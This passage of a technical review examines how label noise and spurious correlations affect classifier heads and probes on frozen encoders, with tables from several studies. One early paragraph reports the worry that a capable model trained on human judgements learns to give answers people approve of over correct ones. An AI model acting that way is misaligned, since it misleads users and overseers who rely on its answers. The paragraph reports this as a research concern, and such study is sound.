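Most of these results assume Gaussian features, squared error or artificial data, but they agree that a head copies label errors when the errors are easy to express in the strong directions of its features and there is enough data or training time to learn them.

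### Does robustness to massive noise settle the question?

According to Chong and colleagues, *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit, Belongie and Shavit, 2017) reported that networks reached high accuracy with as many as a hundred noisy examples for every clean one. If that held for all kinds of error, careless human raters would be a minor problem.

Burns and colleagues worry about systematic errors. Companies train AI assistants on human judgements of which answers are better, and people may misjudge complicated answers in predictable ways. A capable model could then learn to give answers that people would approve of instead of correct ones.

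The massive-noise experiments don't address this worry, because they kept the right label the most probable one. With ten classes and a hundred extra copies of each clean example, labelled at random from all ten, the right label makes up 10.9% of the total and each wrong label 9.9%. With a lead of only about 0.01, the bound requires some 10,000 times as much data as with correct labels. If the extra copies all carried the same wrong label, two for each clean example would make that label the most common.

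The weak-to-strong results are a better argument for the optimistic view. AlexNet's errors were fully predictable from the images, but the DINO probes still corrected some of them. In the language experiments, larger students repeated their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate.

That argument depends on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to express, and human errors may be easier to express. Burns and colleagues point out that their students never trained on text written by weak models, whereas future systems will have trained on a great deal of human writing and may predict human mistakes well. Chong and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned crowd workers' mistakes even at low error rates. On frozen DINOv2 features, the human errors in CIFAR-10's Worst labels reduced a linear head's accuracy far more than random flips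 at the same rate.

That difference may come partly from which classes people confuse and partly from which pictures they get wrong. A test could separate the two by training the same head on labels with random errors drawn from the human transition matrix. If the head lost as much accuracy as it did with the human labels, the class confusions would explain the loss, and a correction based on the matrix could recover much of it. If it lost much less, most of the loss with human labels would come from mistakes tied to particular pictures, which a class-level matrix can't describe.

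## Encoders that were themselves pretrained on noisy labels

Many widely used encoders were pretrained on unreliable labels. CLIP and its open successors, for example, were trained on images paired with text from web pages, and the text often doesn't describe the image. Any damage those errors did to the features remains when the encoder is frozen.

### Good features behind a wrong classifier

A network trained on wrong labels can predict the wrong classes and still have useful features, because its encoder may separate the classes correctly while its output layer gives them the wrong names. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* by training networks on noisy labels and then fitting a new linear head to their features with a few correct labels, usually 10% of the training set. They call the new head's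 test performance the "predictive power" of the features.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained with DivideMix. A ResNet-18 trained on correct labels scored 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 77.1% on CIFAR-100.

| Training labels | DivideMix's own predictions | New head, 10 correct labels per class | New head, 5,000 correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% class-dependent | 56.2 | 88.7 | 93.9 |
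| CIFAR-100, 80% class-dependent | 0.2 | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% symmetric | 75.4 | 74.6 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 31.0 | 32.6 | 37.6 |

In the second row, 80% of each class carried the label of the next class, so a network that learned the labels well got almost every test image wrong. The relative signal strength is zero, and no head trained on those labels alone could have done well. But the features separated the classes nearly as well as features learned from correct labels, and 1,000 correct labels were enough to show this. Zhang and Yao's test would not have detected it because it kept the old classifier.

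Heavy symmetric noise did more lasting damage. On CIFAR-100, the new head recovered only a few points of accuracy, even though Li and colleagues also trained it on 500 images labelled with the network's own predictions.

They prove a simplified version of the class-dependent result. Suppose the correct label is a linear function of some features h(x), and the wrong label is any other function of the same h(x). A network suited to the task learns h from the mixture of correct and wrong labels, and a linear head fitted to correct labels can recover the correct label. The proof assumes that there are more correct labels than features and that the network is trained one module at a time, which is rare in practice.

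### When the features do not survive

Recovery fails when the network is poorly suited to the task. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. A new head on that network's features scored only 38.6%, while DivideMix reached 62.2% with the same architecture.

It also fails when the wrong labels follow a rule that the network learns more easily than the right one. In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 image had a pink pixel added at one of ten positions, and the position was the correct label. The wrong label was the image's original class, such as "cat". Convolutional networks are good at recognising objects but need many examples to learn the pixel rule.

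| Share of labels replaced by the original class | Convolutional network, new head | Fully connected network, new head |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| 75% | 14.99 | 100.00 |
| 90% | 10.70 | 98.66 |
| 100% | 10.15 | 99.65 |

At 75% label noise, the convolutional network's features retained almost no information about the pixel's position, and a head trained on them with correct labels did little better than guessing.

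The last row also shows a weakness of the test. None of those training labels depended on the pixel, so the fully connected network can't have learned the pixel's position from them. Its layers probably passed the information through. In experiments on graphs, Li and colleagues likewise found that one untrained network predicted the target almost exactly. A high score for a new head therefore shows that the information is present, but pretraining may not have put it there.

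### Transfer to new tasks

Li and colleagues refitted the head on the task that the network had trained on, but people who download an encoder usually want it for a different task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*. They trained ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of its labels flipped at random, and CLIP models on YFCC15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, with captions swapped between images at the same rates. The original datasets already contain errors, so these rates count only the added ones.

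They froze each encoder and trained linear probes on 14 datasets, including CIFAR, flowers, cars, satellite images and tissue slides. They call these tasks in-domain because the training and test images in each dataset are of the same kind. For the out-of-domain tests, they used DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes in several styles. They trained the probe on either photographs or sketches and tested it on the other styles, such as paintings and clip art.

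In-domain accuracy rose slightly with 5% or 10% pretraining noise, then fell at higher noise levels. Out-of-domain accuracy fell with any added noise and kept falling as noise increased.

The in-domain benefit is very small. The table shows each model's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the 14 tasks with what Chen and colleagues call MLP tuning, which puts a small trainable network between the frozen features and the classifier. The CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy is zero-shot, obtained by matching images to class names without training a head.

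| Added pretraining noise | ImageNet encoder: accuracy on ImageNet | ImageNet encoder: 14 tasks | YFCC15M encoder: zero-shot on ImageNet | YFCC15M encoder: 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96 | 73.96 | 32.64 | 66.11 |
| 5% | 79.18 | 73.97 | 30.86 | 66.19 |
| 10% | 78.61 | 73.13 | 29.54 | 65.93 |

Gains of 0.01 and 0.08 points are probably smaller than the difference between two pretraining runs of the same encoder with different random seeds. It is safer to conclude that 5% random noise does not measurably harm in-domain transfer, although it lowers the ImageNet encoder's score on its pretraining task by 0.8 points.

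Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, repeated the experiments with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and with up to 27 million captioned images, and found the same pattern. On the pretraining task, the transformer was more sensitive to noise than the ResNet-50. With 30% noise, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.7% to 68.1%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 80.0% to 73.1%.

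They also varied how much of the encoder the new task could change. The differences between clean and noisy encoders shrank when they trained adapters inside the encoder. Full fine-tuning shrank them further, nearly to nothing for ResNet-50, but left a clear gap for the transformer. Pretraining errors therefore matter most when the encoder is frozen, at least when the new task's labels are correct.

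In one experiment, only the ImageNet classes related to those in CIFAR-100 had label errors. A little noise still helped in-domain probes, but accuracy on the related tasks (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) began to fall at a lower noise rate than accuracy on unrelated tasks such as classifying food or satellite images. The overall noise rate of a pretraining set is therefore a poor guide for a user whose classes are the badly labelled ones.

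### How noise changes the features

To find out what the noise had done, Chen and colleagues passed each new dataset through the frozen encoders and computed the singular values σᵢ of the features. As in the ridge formula, these measure how much the images vary along each direction. Two summary numbers describe them:

$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{LSVR} = -\log p_1,\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

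Singular value entropy (SVE) is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions. The largest singular value ratio (LSVR) is the negative logarithm of the largest singular value's share of the sum, so it rises as that share falls. If four singular values change from 7, 1, 1, 1 to 4, 2, 2, 2, SVE rises from 0.94 to 1.33 and LSVR from 0.36 to 0.92.

Both numbers rose with pretraining noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that an encoder needs extra directions to fit wrong labels. A few extra directions give a new head more features to use, which might explain the small in-domain gain, but with more noise the extra directions mostly encode the label errors. They link the out-of-domain loss to the weakening of the strongest direction, a direction that earlier work on adapting classifiers to new kinds of images had associated with transfer.

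This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Entropy keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall, so a given value doesn't show whether the extra directions are useful.

A flatter spectrum should also make it easier for a head trained with a weight penalty to fit wrong labels in the new task. Chen and colleagues tested encoders pretrained on noisy labels on CIFAR with up to 50% of the new labels flipped, and the encoders with 5% or 10% pretraining noise usually still beat the clean one. But their probes had no weight penalty, and without one the singular values don't affect how much label noise a least-squares head fits.

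### NMTune

Chen and colleagues designed a remedy, NMTune, that leaves the encoder frozen. A network with one hidden layer maps the old features F to new features Z, and a classifier on Z trains with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + 0.01\,(\mathcal L_{\text{MSE}}+\mathcal L_{\text{COV}}+\mathcal L_{\text{SVD}}).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. L_MSE is the squared distance between the normalised old and new features, so it keeps what the encoder learned. L_COV penalises correlation between different coordinates of Z, which spreads the variation over more directions. L_SVD is −σ₁/Σσⱼ, which rewards a larger share for the strongest direction. The last two terms partly conflict, and the aim is to have one dominant direction and many other useful ones.

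With the clean ImageNet encoder, average accuracy over the 14 tasks was 73.96% without the three extra terms and 75.06% with them. The covariance term alone raised it to 74.41%, while L_SVD alone lowered it to 72.21%. However, Chen and colleagues included L_SVD mainly to help out-of-domain transfer, which this comparison did not test.

NMTune improved clean encoders about as much as noisy ones. Its gains on the ImageNet encoders were 1.1 points at 0% noise, 0.9 at 5% and 1.1 at 10%. Chen and colleagues say that it corrects the effect of noise because the clean encoder again performs best, but on YFCC15M the 5% encoder still narrowly led the clean one, by 67.44% to 67.34%. NMTune looks like a better way to train a head in general, with little sign that it specifically corrects the effect of noise.

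The same doubt applies to their tests on downloaded encoders, whose pretraining data contain an unknown amount of noise. JFT-300M contains images with noisy labels, ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, and LAION-2B contains about two billion images with web captions.

| Encoder and pretraining data | In-domain: linear probe | In-domain: MLP tuning | In-domain: NMTune | Out-of-domain: linear probe | Out-of-domain: MLP tuning | Out-of-domain: NMTune |
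|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, JFT-300M | 76.72 | 76.87 | 77.63 | 44.13 | 45.95 | 46.84 |
| ResNet-152x2, ImageNet-21K | 77.51 | 77.58 | 78.43 | 40.82 | 41.73 | 42.42 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet-21K | 81.91 | 82.51 | 84.16 | 50.88 | 51.21 | 52.35 |
| ConvNext-L, LAION-2B | 88.86 | 88.53 | 89.48 | 66.86 | 68.43 | 70.30 |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B | 86.85 | 87.23 | 88.57 | 66.89 | 69.50 | 70.47 |

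NMTune beat MLP tuning by 0.8 to 1.7 points in-domain and 0.7 to 1.9 out-of-domain. None of these encoders has a counterpart pretrained on clean data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from undoing noise. When more than about 40% of the labels for the new task were wrong, NMTune did worse than a plain linear probe, probably because its extra layer can memorise errors.

### Rotated directions and flattened features

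Later papers call the harm from pretraining errors "catastrophic inheritance", the term in the title of a position paper, *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024). These later papers differ from the 2023 study, and from one another, on which property of the features matters most.

*Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* (2026) reports that mild noise can leave the singular values almost unchanged but clearly rotate the strongest directions. SVE and LSVR can't detect this rotation because they depend only on the singular values. The paper measures it with a "principal directional angle" between the directions of a clean encoder and those of a noisy one.

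If label noise only rotated the axes of the feature space, a retrained linear head could rotate its weights to match and make the same predictions. The harm has to come from a change in which differences between images are strong, for example if the difference between cats and dogs moved from a strong direction to a weak one. Two encoders pretrained on the same labels from different random starts also end up with different axes. The angle between the axes of a clean-label encoder and a noisy-label encoder therefore means little unless it is compared with the angle that different random starts produce.

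The proposed remedy, Feature Geometry Stabilization (FGS), again trains a small network on frozen features, but adds three terms to the loss. One penalises inconsistent results when random noise corrupts some of the feature values, another regularises the variance of the activations, and a third keeps the features consistent with the original ones.

FGS reduces the accuracy lost to pretraining noise by less than its name suggests. In the paper's supplement, the researchers trained on DomainNet sketches and averaged accuracy over sketches, photographs, paintings and clip art. With the ImageNet ResNet-50 frozen and one choice of weights for the three terms, FGS scored 43.9% with the clean encoder, 42.9% with 5% pretraining noise and 41.0% with 20%. The drop at 5% noise was one percentage point, although Chen and colleagues describe the out-of-domain harm from that much noise as drastic.

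With full fine-tuning alone, the scores were 40.4%, 40.5% and 40.2%, so the effect of pretraining noise disappeared. Adding FGS to fine-tuning raised all three scores by 2.6 to 2.9 points, so FGS, like NMTune, helped clean and noisy encoders about equally.

On the three styles absent from training, however, fine-tuning did slightly worse than keeping the encoder frozen. The encoder pretrained on clean labels and fine-tuned on sketches with FGS averaged 35.4%, while a frozen encoder pretrained with 20% wrong labels averaged 36.2% with only the first FGS term.

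Sun, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretraining to Pathology*, looked for the same problem in medicine. They pretrained encoders on ImageNet with up to 30% of the labels wrong, then trained linear probes on tissue slides, skin lesions and chest X-rays. As noise rose, the skewness and kurtosis of the features fell. Skewness measures how lopsided a feature's values are, and kurtosis measures how often they are extreme. Both are high for a feature that stays near zero on most images and responds strongly to a few, and such features help to separate fine-grained classes. Sun and colleagues add two terms to the training loss to restore skewness and kurtosis. They report consistent gains, including on PLIP, an encoder trained on pathology images from Twitter.

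### Judging an encoder whose pretraining labels are unknown

Users can't determine an encoder's noise rate from its features. Researchers could detect changes in singular value entropy, the directional angle and the skewness of features because they compared encoders that differed only in label noise. A single entropy value depends on the architecture, the number of features and the new dataset as well as the noise, and nobody has published a threshold that marks an encoder as noisy.

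Users who have some correct labels can measure whether the features are good enough for their task. If a head trained on correct labels does well and one trained on the noisy labels does badly, the problem is in the new labels or the head's training. If the head does badly even with plenty of correct labels, the features probably lack the information in a form that the head can use, as they did for the convolutional network and the pink pixel. The user may then need a different encoder or fine-tuning. The head in this check also needs a tuned penalty, because there will usually be few correct labels.

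Pretraining with 5% label noise lowered only out-of-domain accuracy, so someone who compared two encoders on familiar images could pick the one that does worse on other kinds. To detect this, they need correctly labelled examples from the conditions in which they will use the classifier.

For tasks like the 14 in-domain ones, modest random noise in the pretraining labels is a minor reason to reject an encoder. Up to 10% noise changed average accuracy by less than a point, whereas the downloaded encoders differed from one another by as much as 12 points. The ones trained on LAION-2B's web captions did best, though they also differ from the others in size, architecture and training method.

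These results are reassuring only about random errors at moderate scale. Apart from the test with CIFAR-100's classes, Chen and colleagues flipped labels and swapped captions without regard to what the images showed. Errors in web captions are often systematic, for example when a caption names where a photograph was taken and ignores the objects in it. No one has measured how a controlled amount of that kind of error affects an encoder trained on billions of images.

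## Training only a classifier head on a biased encoder

An encoder trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass and camels on sand may represent the ground more clearly than the animal. A classifier head trained on its frozen features with noisy labels may learn well despite the wrong labels but still classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

*From Global to Local* (2025), a study of social bias in CLIP, distinguishes unequal accuracy across groups of people from reliance on a correlation between a group and an outcome. This section is about the second kind of bias, which often causes the first.

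### A core feature and a spurious feature

A model with two features shows how label noise and bias interact. The class y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the two are equally common. The background a is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches the class with probability κ, so the correlation between y and a is ρ = 2κ − 1. The encoder supplies a core feature, equal to y plus random noise of variance σ_c², and a spurious feature, equal to a plus random noise of variance σ_s². *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies probes with a model of this kind.

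With unlimited data and no penalty, least squares gives the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[x\,y],\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma_c^2 & \rho\\ \rho & 1+\sigma_s^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbb{E}[x\,y]=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ \rho\end{pmatrix},$$

which works out to

$$w_c=\frac{1+\sigma_s^2-\rho^2}{D},\qquad w_s=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_c^2}{D},\qquad D=(1+\sigma_c^2)(1+\sigma_s^2)-\rho^2.$$

The head uses the background because the encoder's information about the animal is imperfect. If the core feature were exact (σ_c² = 0), the head would give the background no weight.

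With κ = 0.9, σ_c² = 0.5 and σ_s² = 0.1, the encoder represents the background with less noise than the animal, and the head's weights are 0.455 for the core feature and 0.396 for the spurious one. If the feature noise is Gaussian, the head classifies 99.3% of images correctly when the background matches the animal and 56.8% when it conflicts. A head that used only the core feature would be 92.1% accurate in both groups. Ordinary training still favours the biased head because its average accuracy is higher, at 95.1%.

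Now flip each label at random with probability p. The features don't change, so Σ stays the same. Each product xy keeps its sign with probability 1 − p and reverses it with probability p, so the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p:

$$\tilde w = \Sigma^{-1}(1-2p)\,\mathbb{E}[x\,y] = (1-2p)\,w.$$

With two classes, flipping labels at random with probability p shrinks both of the head's weights by the same factor, 1 − 2p. Every prediction stays the same, so the noise does not change how much the head relies on the background. Flip rates that differ between the classes also scale both weights equally, but they shift the decision boundary towards one class.

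Suppose instead that an annotator sometimes labels the ground and not the animal. With probability q the label is a instead of y. The weights become a mixture,

$$\tilde w = (1-q)\,w + q\,w^{(a)},\qquad w^{(a)}=\frac{1}{D}\begin{pmatrix}\rho\,\sigma_s^2\\ 1+\sigma_c^2-\rho^2\end{pmatrix},$$

where w^(a) is the head that would best predict the background. In the example, w^(a) has a core weight of 0.08 and a spurious weight of 0.85. Only images with a conflicting background get a wrong label this way, so the share of wrong labels is just q(1 − κ).

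| Labels | Share wrong | Spurious weight ÷ core weight | Clean accuracy, all images | Clean accuracy, conflicting images | Accuracy against labels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0.87 | 95.1 | 56.8 | 95.1 |
| Random flips | 40% | 0.87 | 95.1 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Follow the background, q = 0.2 | 2% | 1.28 | 93.4 | 36.5 | 94.0 |
| Follow the background, q = 0.5 | 5% | 2.33 | 90.9 | 9.6 | 95.0 |
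| Follow the background, q = 1 | 10% | 10.75 | 90.0 | 0.2 | 99.9 |

A 40% rate of random label errors does not lower accuracy here, but a 2% rate of errors that follow the background lowers it by 20 points on the conflicting images. In the last row, the head gets nearly all of the conflicting images wrong, yet it has its highest score on held-out labels from the same annotators.

These results are exact only for squared error and unlimited data. With logistic regression, the two weights may not shrink by exactly the same factor. In a finite sample, random flips also add variance to the weights, as in the ridge formula above.

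### How a stronger penalty can increase the bias

A stronger penalty suits noisier labels, but it can change the relative weights of the two features. In the model, the penalty adds β to each diagonal entry of Σ. Random label flips still scale both weights equally when β is fixed, but a larger β changes their ratio.

If the encoder records the background on a scale five times larger, this makes no difference without a weight penalty, because the head can use a weight five times smaller. With the penalty at β = 1, the small weight on the background is penalized less than the larger weight on the animal, so the head shifts towards the background. Its accuracy on conflicting images drops from 56.8% to 8.9%, even with correct labels.

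Holstege and colleagues prove the general version for logistic regression, where the penalty also favours directions with high variance. Spurious features such as backgrounds often lie along these directions. To counter this, they whiten the features, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. On Waterbirds, a standard test set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, whitening raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination of class and spurious attribute it handles worst) by 13.5 points. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another and the spurious feature is negation words.

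Whitening is riskier when labels are noisy. It makes the weak directions as strong as the rest, so a penalty no longer keeps the head from using them to memorise random label errors. Holstege and colleagues soften the rescaling of very weak directions with a statistical correction, but their benchmarks have no added label noise. Nobody seems to have measured whether whitening still helps when 20% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

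### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

The optimistic view is that a biased network usually learns the core features too, and only its last layer weights them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no images of birds on the wrong background, compared with 240 of 4,795 in the original training set. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data.

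Deep feature reweighting trains a whole network on the biased data, discards the head and freezes the rest. It then fits a new logistic regression to a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Because this set is small compared with the number of features, the regression includes a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
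|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA hair colour (gender) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (negation words) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments toxicity (identity terms) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The new head matched methods that retrain the whole network with group information. Its average accuracy fell each time because the spurious feature helps on data that resemble the training set.

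The improvement comes from the balance of the new data, and refitting alone does little. Some researchers had reported gains from retraining on a held-out part of the same biased training set, but *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) left open why this worked. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 separately for the first training and for the retraining. The new head did clearly better only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. It showed no real gain when the imbalance was the same, and did worse when the imbalance was greater. This matches the two-feature model, where the ratio of the weights depends on ρ in the head's training data.

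Kirichenko and colleagues also tested an encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ResNets trained this way classify objects largely by texture, whereas people go by shape. On images whose texture and shape conflict, the network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its head on restyled pictures without the usual textures raised that to 34.0% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained entirely on the restyled pictures classified by shape 81.4% of the time, so a new head could correct only part of the texture bias.

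### Core features that the encoder learned poorly

A new head can't use a core feature that the network failed to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit on top, which was the spurious feature, and another picture below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group. If the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new head trained on the frozen features could still classify it. If it was a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit, the new head did poorly. The last layer can also lose features that earlier layers contain. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, trained the new classifier on selected features from every layer and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

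Label noise can itself prevent the encoder from learning the core feature. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) analyse a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. The label equals a core signal plus noise of variance η_core², and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance η_spu². Wrong labels raise η_core². Training puts a share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2}$$

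of the weight on the core signal and the rest on the spurious feature. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, α is 0.2. A head retrained where the spurious correlation is gone would have to multiply the core signal by five to predict the label, and this also multiplies the leftover spurious feature, which is now only noise. Ye and colleagues prove that the error after retraining stays within a factor 1 + η_core²/η_spu² of the best possible when the core noise is the smaller of the two. When it is larger, the error can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with the same ratio.

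Their remedy is to learn some features without the labels. They take an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, compute the principal components of its features on the new images, and freeze those components. They then train a second copy of the encoder on the labels, together with a head that uses both sets of features. Finally, they retrain the head on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after this retraining. The test labels were correct, but the labels for training and retraining both contained errors.

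| Wrong labels | No frozen features | Half frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

The fully frozen encoder lost almost nothing. The trained one lost over seven points with only 10% wrong labels, far more than random label flips at that rate usually cause.

The loss was probably this large because of how Ye and colleagues chose which labels to flip. They kept label and background in agreement on 95% of images while the agreement between label and bird fell. To do this, they took half of the flipped images from those with a mismatched background, which made up only 5% of the training set. At 10% noise, this relabels practically every mismatched bird to agree with its background, so the errors follow the bias. The retraining set had balanced backgrounds, so the same procedure produced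 errors unrelated to the background, which the two-feature model predicts a head can tolerate.

This strongly supports freezing the encoder when label errors follow a spurious feature, provided that the encoder was trained on other data and the head is trained on balanced data.

### Bias that survives a balanced dataset

A classifier head trained on a frozen encoder can inherit the encoder's biases. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained an encoder on the modified dataset, and trained heads for other tasks on its frozen features. None of the training images for the new tasks contained the square, but adding it to test images made the heads misclassify pictures they had classified correctly before, on a range of tasks. The effect appeared even when few of the ImageNet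 pictures had the square, and it did not grow steadily with their number.

They then put the square on new training images of every class at random, so that it did not predict the class. Training on these images only reduced the effect when the encoder was frozen, but removed it when the whole network was fine-tuned.

In the two-feature model, a balanced dataset has ρ = 0 and the spurious weight is zero. A real encoder can behave differently because one of its features may mix the two signals. If the feature that responds to dogs also responds to yellow squares, a head that uses it to recognise dogs will also respond to the squares. The head can cancel that response only if another feature represents the squares separately.

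Ordinary biases had a similar effect. Salman and colleagues trained an encoder to judge age from faces in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then trained a head on that encoder using equal numbers of old and young men and women. The resulting classifier was still more likely to label men than women as old. Bias also transferred from an unaltered ImageNet encoder. A round yellow shape is strong evidence for "tennis ball" in ImageNet, and pasting one onto CIFAR-10 pictures skewed the predictions of a network built on that encoder. It didn't skew the predictions of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 in this way.

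This is compatible with the findings of Kirichenko and colleagues, who measured accuracy in the worst group. A head can be accurate in every group and still react to a misleading cue. Fine-tuning removes the planted bias, but when labels are noisy, it also exposes the encoder to the wrong ones.

Another approach is to remove the biased direction from the frozen features. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested such methods on UrbanCars, a vehicle dataset with two spurious features, the background and an object placed beside the vehicle. A plain linear head on CLIP features reached 81.2% accuracy overall and 38.7% in the worst group. PRISM, which uses a language model to list possible spurious features and then projects them out, cut worst-group accuracy to 3.2%. When PRISM was given the two actual spurious features, worst-group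 accuracy was still only 17.7%. They suggest that the directions for background and object overlap (their cosine similarity is 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other, which the head then relies on.

Their own method needs no description of the bias. It finds pairs of images with different labels but very similar features. The two images shared a spurious feature in 94.8% of the selected pairs, compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different labels. A linear map that pushes such pairs apart raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%.

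### Retraining with wrong labels

Methods like this one find the bias by looking for examples whose labels disagree with their features, but a labelling mistake produces the same disagreement. Two similar pictures with different labels may show a cow and a camel, both on sand, or two camels, one of them mislabelled.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) showed in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that label noise can badly hurt two methods for retraining a last layer without group labels. Both methods use the examples that a biased classifier gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority groups. RAD gives these examples extra weight, and SELF retrains only on the ones with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when retraining labels are randomly flipped.

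| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group sizes (groups known) | 92.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 78.1 |
| Equal group weights (groups known) | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| RAD after a neighbour vote | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples conflict with the bias and 10% of the labels are flipped. The biased classifier then disagrees with the labels of about 95 mislabelled ordinary examples and at most 45 correctly labelled conflicting ones. Picking the examples with the highest losses makes this worse, and a head trained mostly on wrong labels learns to give the opposite of the right answer. The methods that were given the groups held up much better, as the two-feature model predicts for random flips. They still lost 7 to 14 points at 30% noise, probably because the retraining set was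 small for 2,048 features.

The same problem affects methods that train the whole network. At 10% noise on Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues retrained the head of a network trained with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples, and got 78.6% worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training followed by the same retraining gave 87.6%.

Cleaning the labels can discard the examples that would correct the bias. In the two-feature example, keeping only the images whose label agrees with the head's prediction retains 99% of the correctly labelled images with a matching background but only 57% of those with a conflicting background.

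The neighbour vote in the last row of the table replaces each label with the majority label among the nearest images in feature space. It worked well because the encoder had been trained on the same task with correct labels, which gathered each class into a tight cluster. Stromberg and colleagues relax that assumption by citing work that found features "typically robust to label noise", but they did not test it here. On a general encoder, the nearest neighbours may share a background rather than a class. In the frozen features that Mertia and colleagues examined, two vehicles of the same class on the same background had an average similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. A vote among such neighbours could easily overturn correct labels on the conflicting images.

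Errors in the group annotations also hurt methods that rely on them. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) report in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that RAD, which needs no annotations, beat the leading methods that use them once 5% of the annotations were wrong.

### Probes on language models

A probe on a language model's activations is a head on a frozen encoder, and its training labels often correlate with something other than the intended concept. For example, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2 models to tell true statements from false ones. To check that the probes weren't just detecting probable text, they also trained probes on text with no factual content, labelled by whether its last word was the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely.

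For simple statements about Spanish vocabulary, truth and probability are strongly correlated (r = 0.95), and the likelihood probes classified these statements well. Inserting "not" reverses the correlation. The most likely way to finish "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about cities and Spanish words, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. On datasets like these, the likelihood probes did worse than chance. Like the head in the last row of the two-feature table, they had learned the property their labels described, which here was likelihood.

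Adding the negated statements to the training data improved truth probes, because a probe cannot fit both sets with a single weight on probability. Pairing "larger than" with "smaller than" statements also improved them, even on datasets with a completely different structure.

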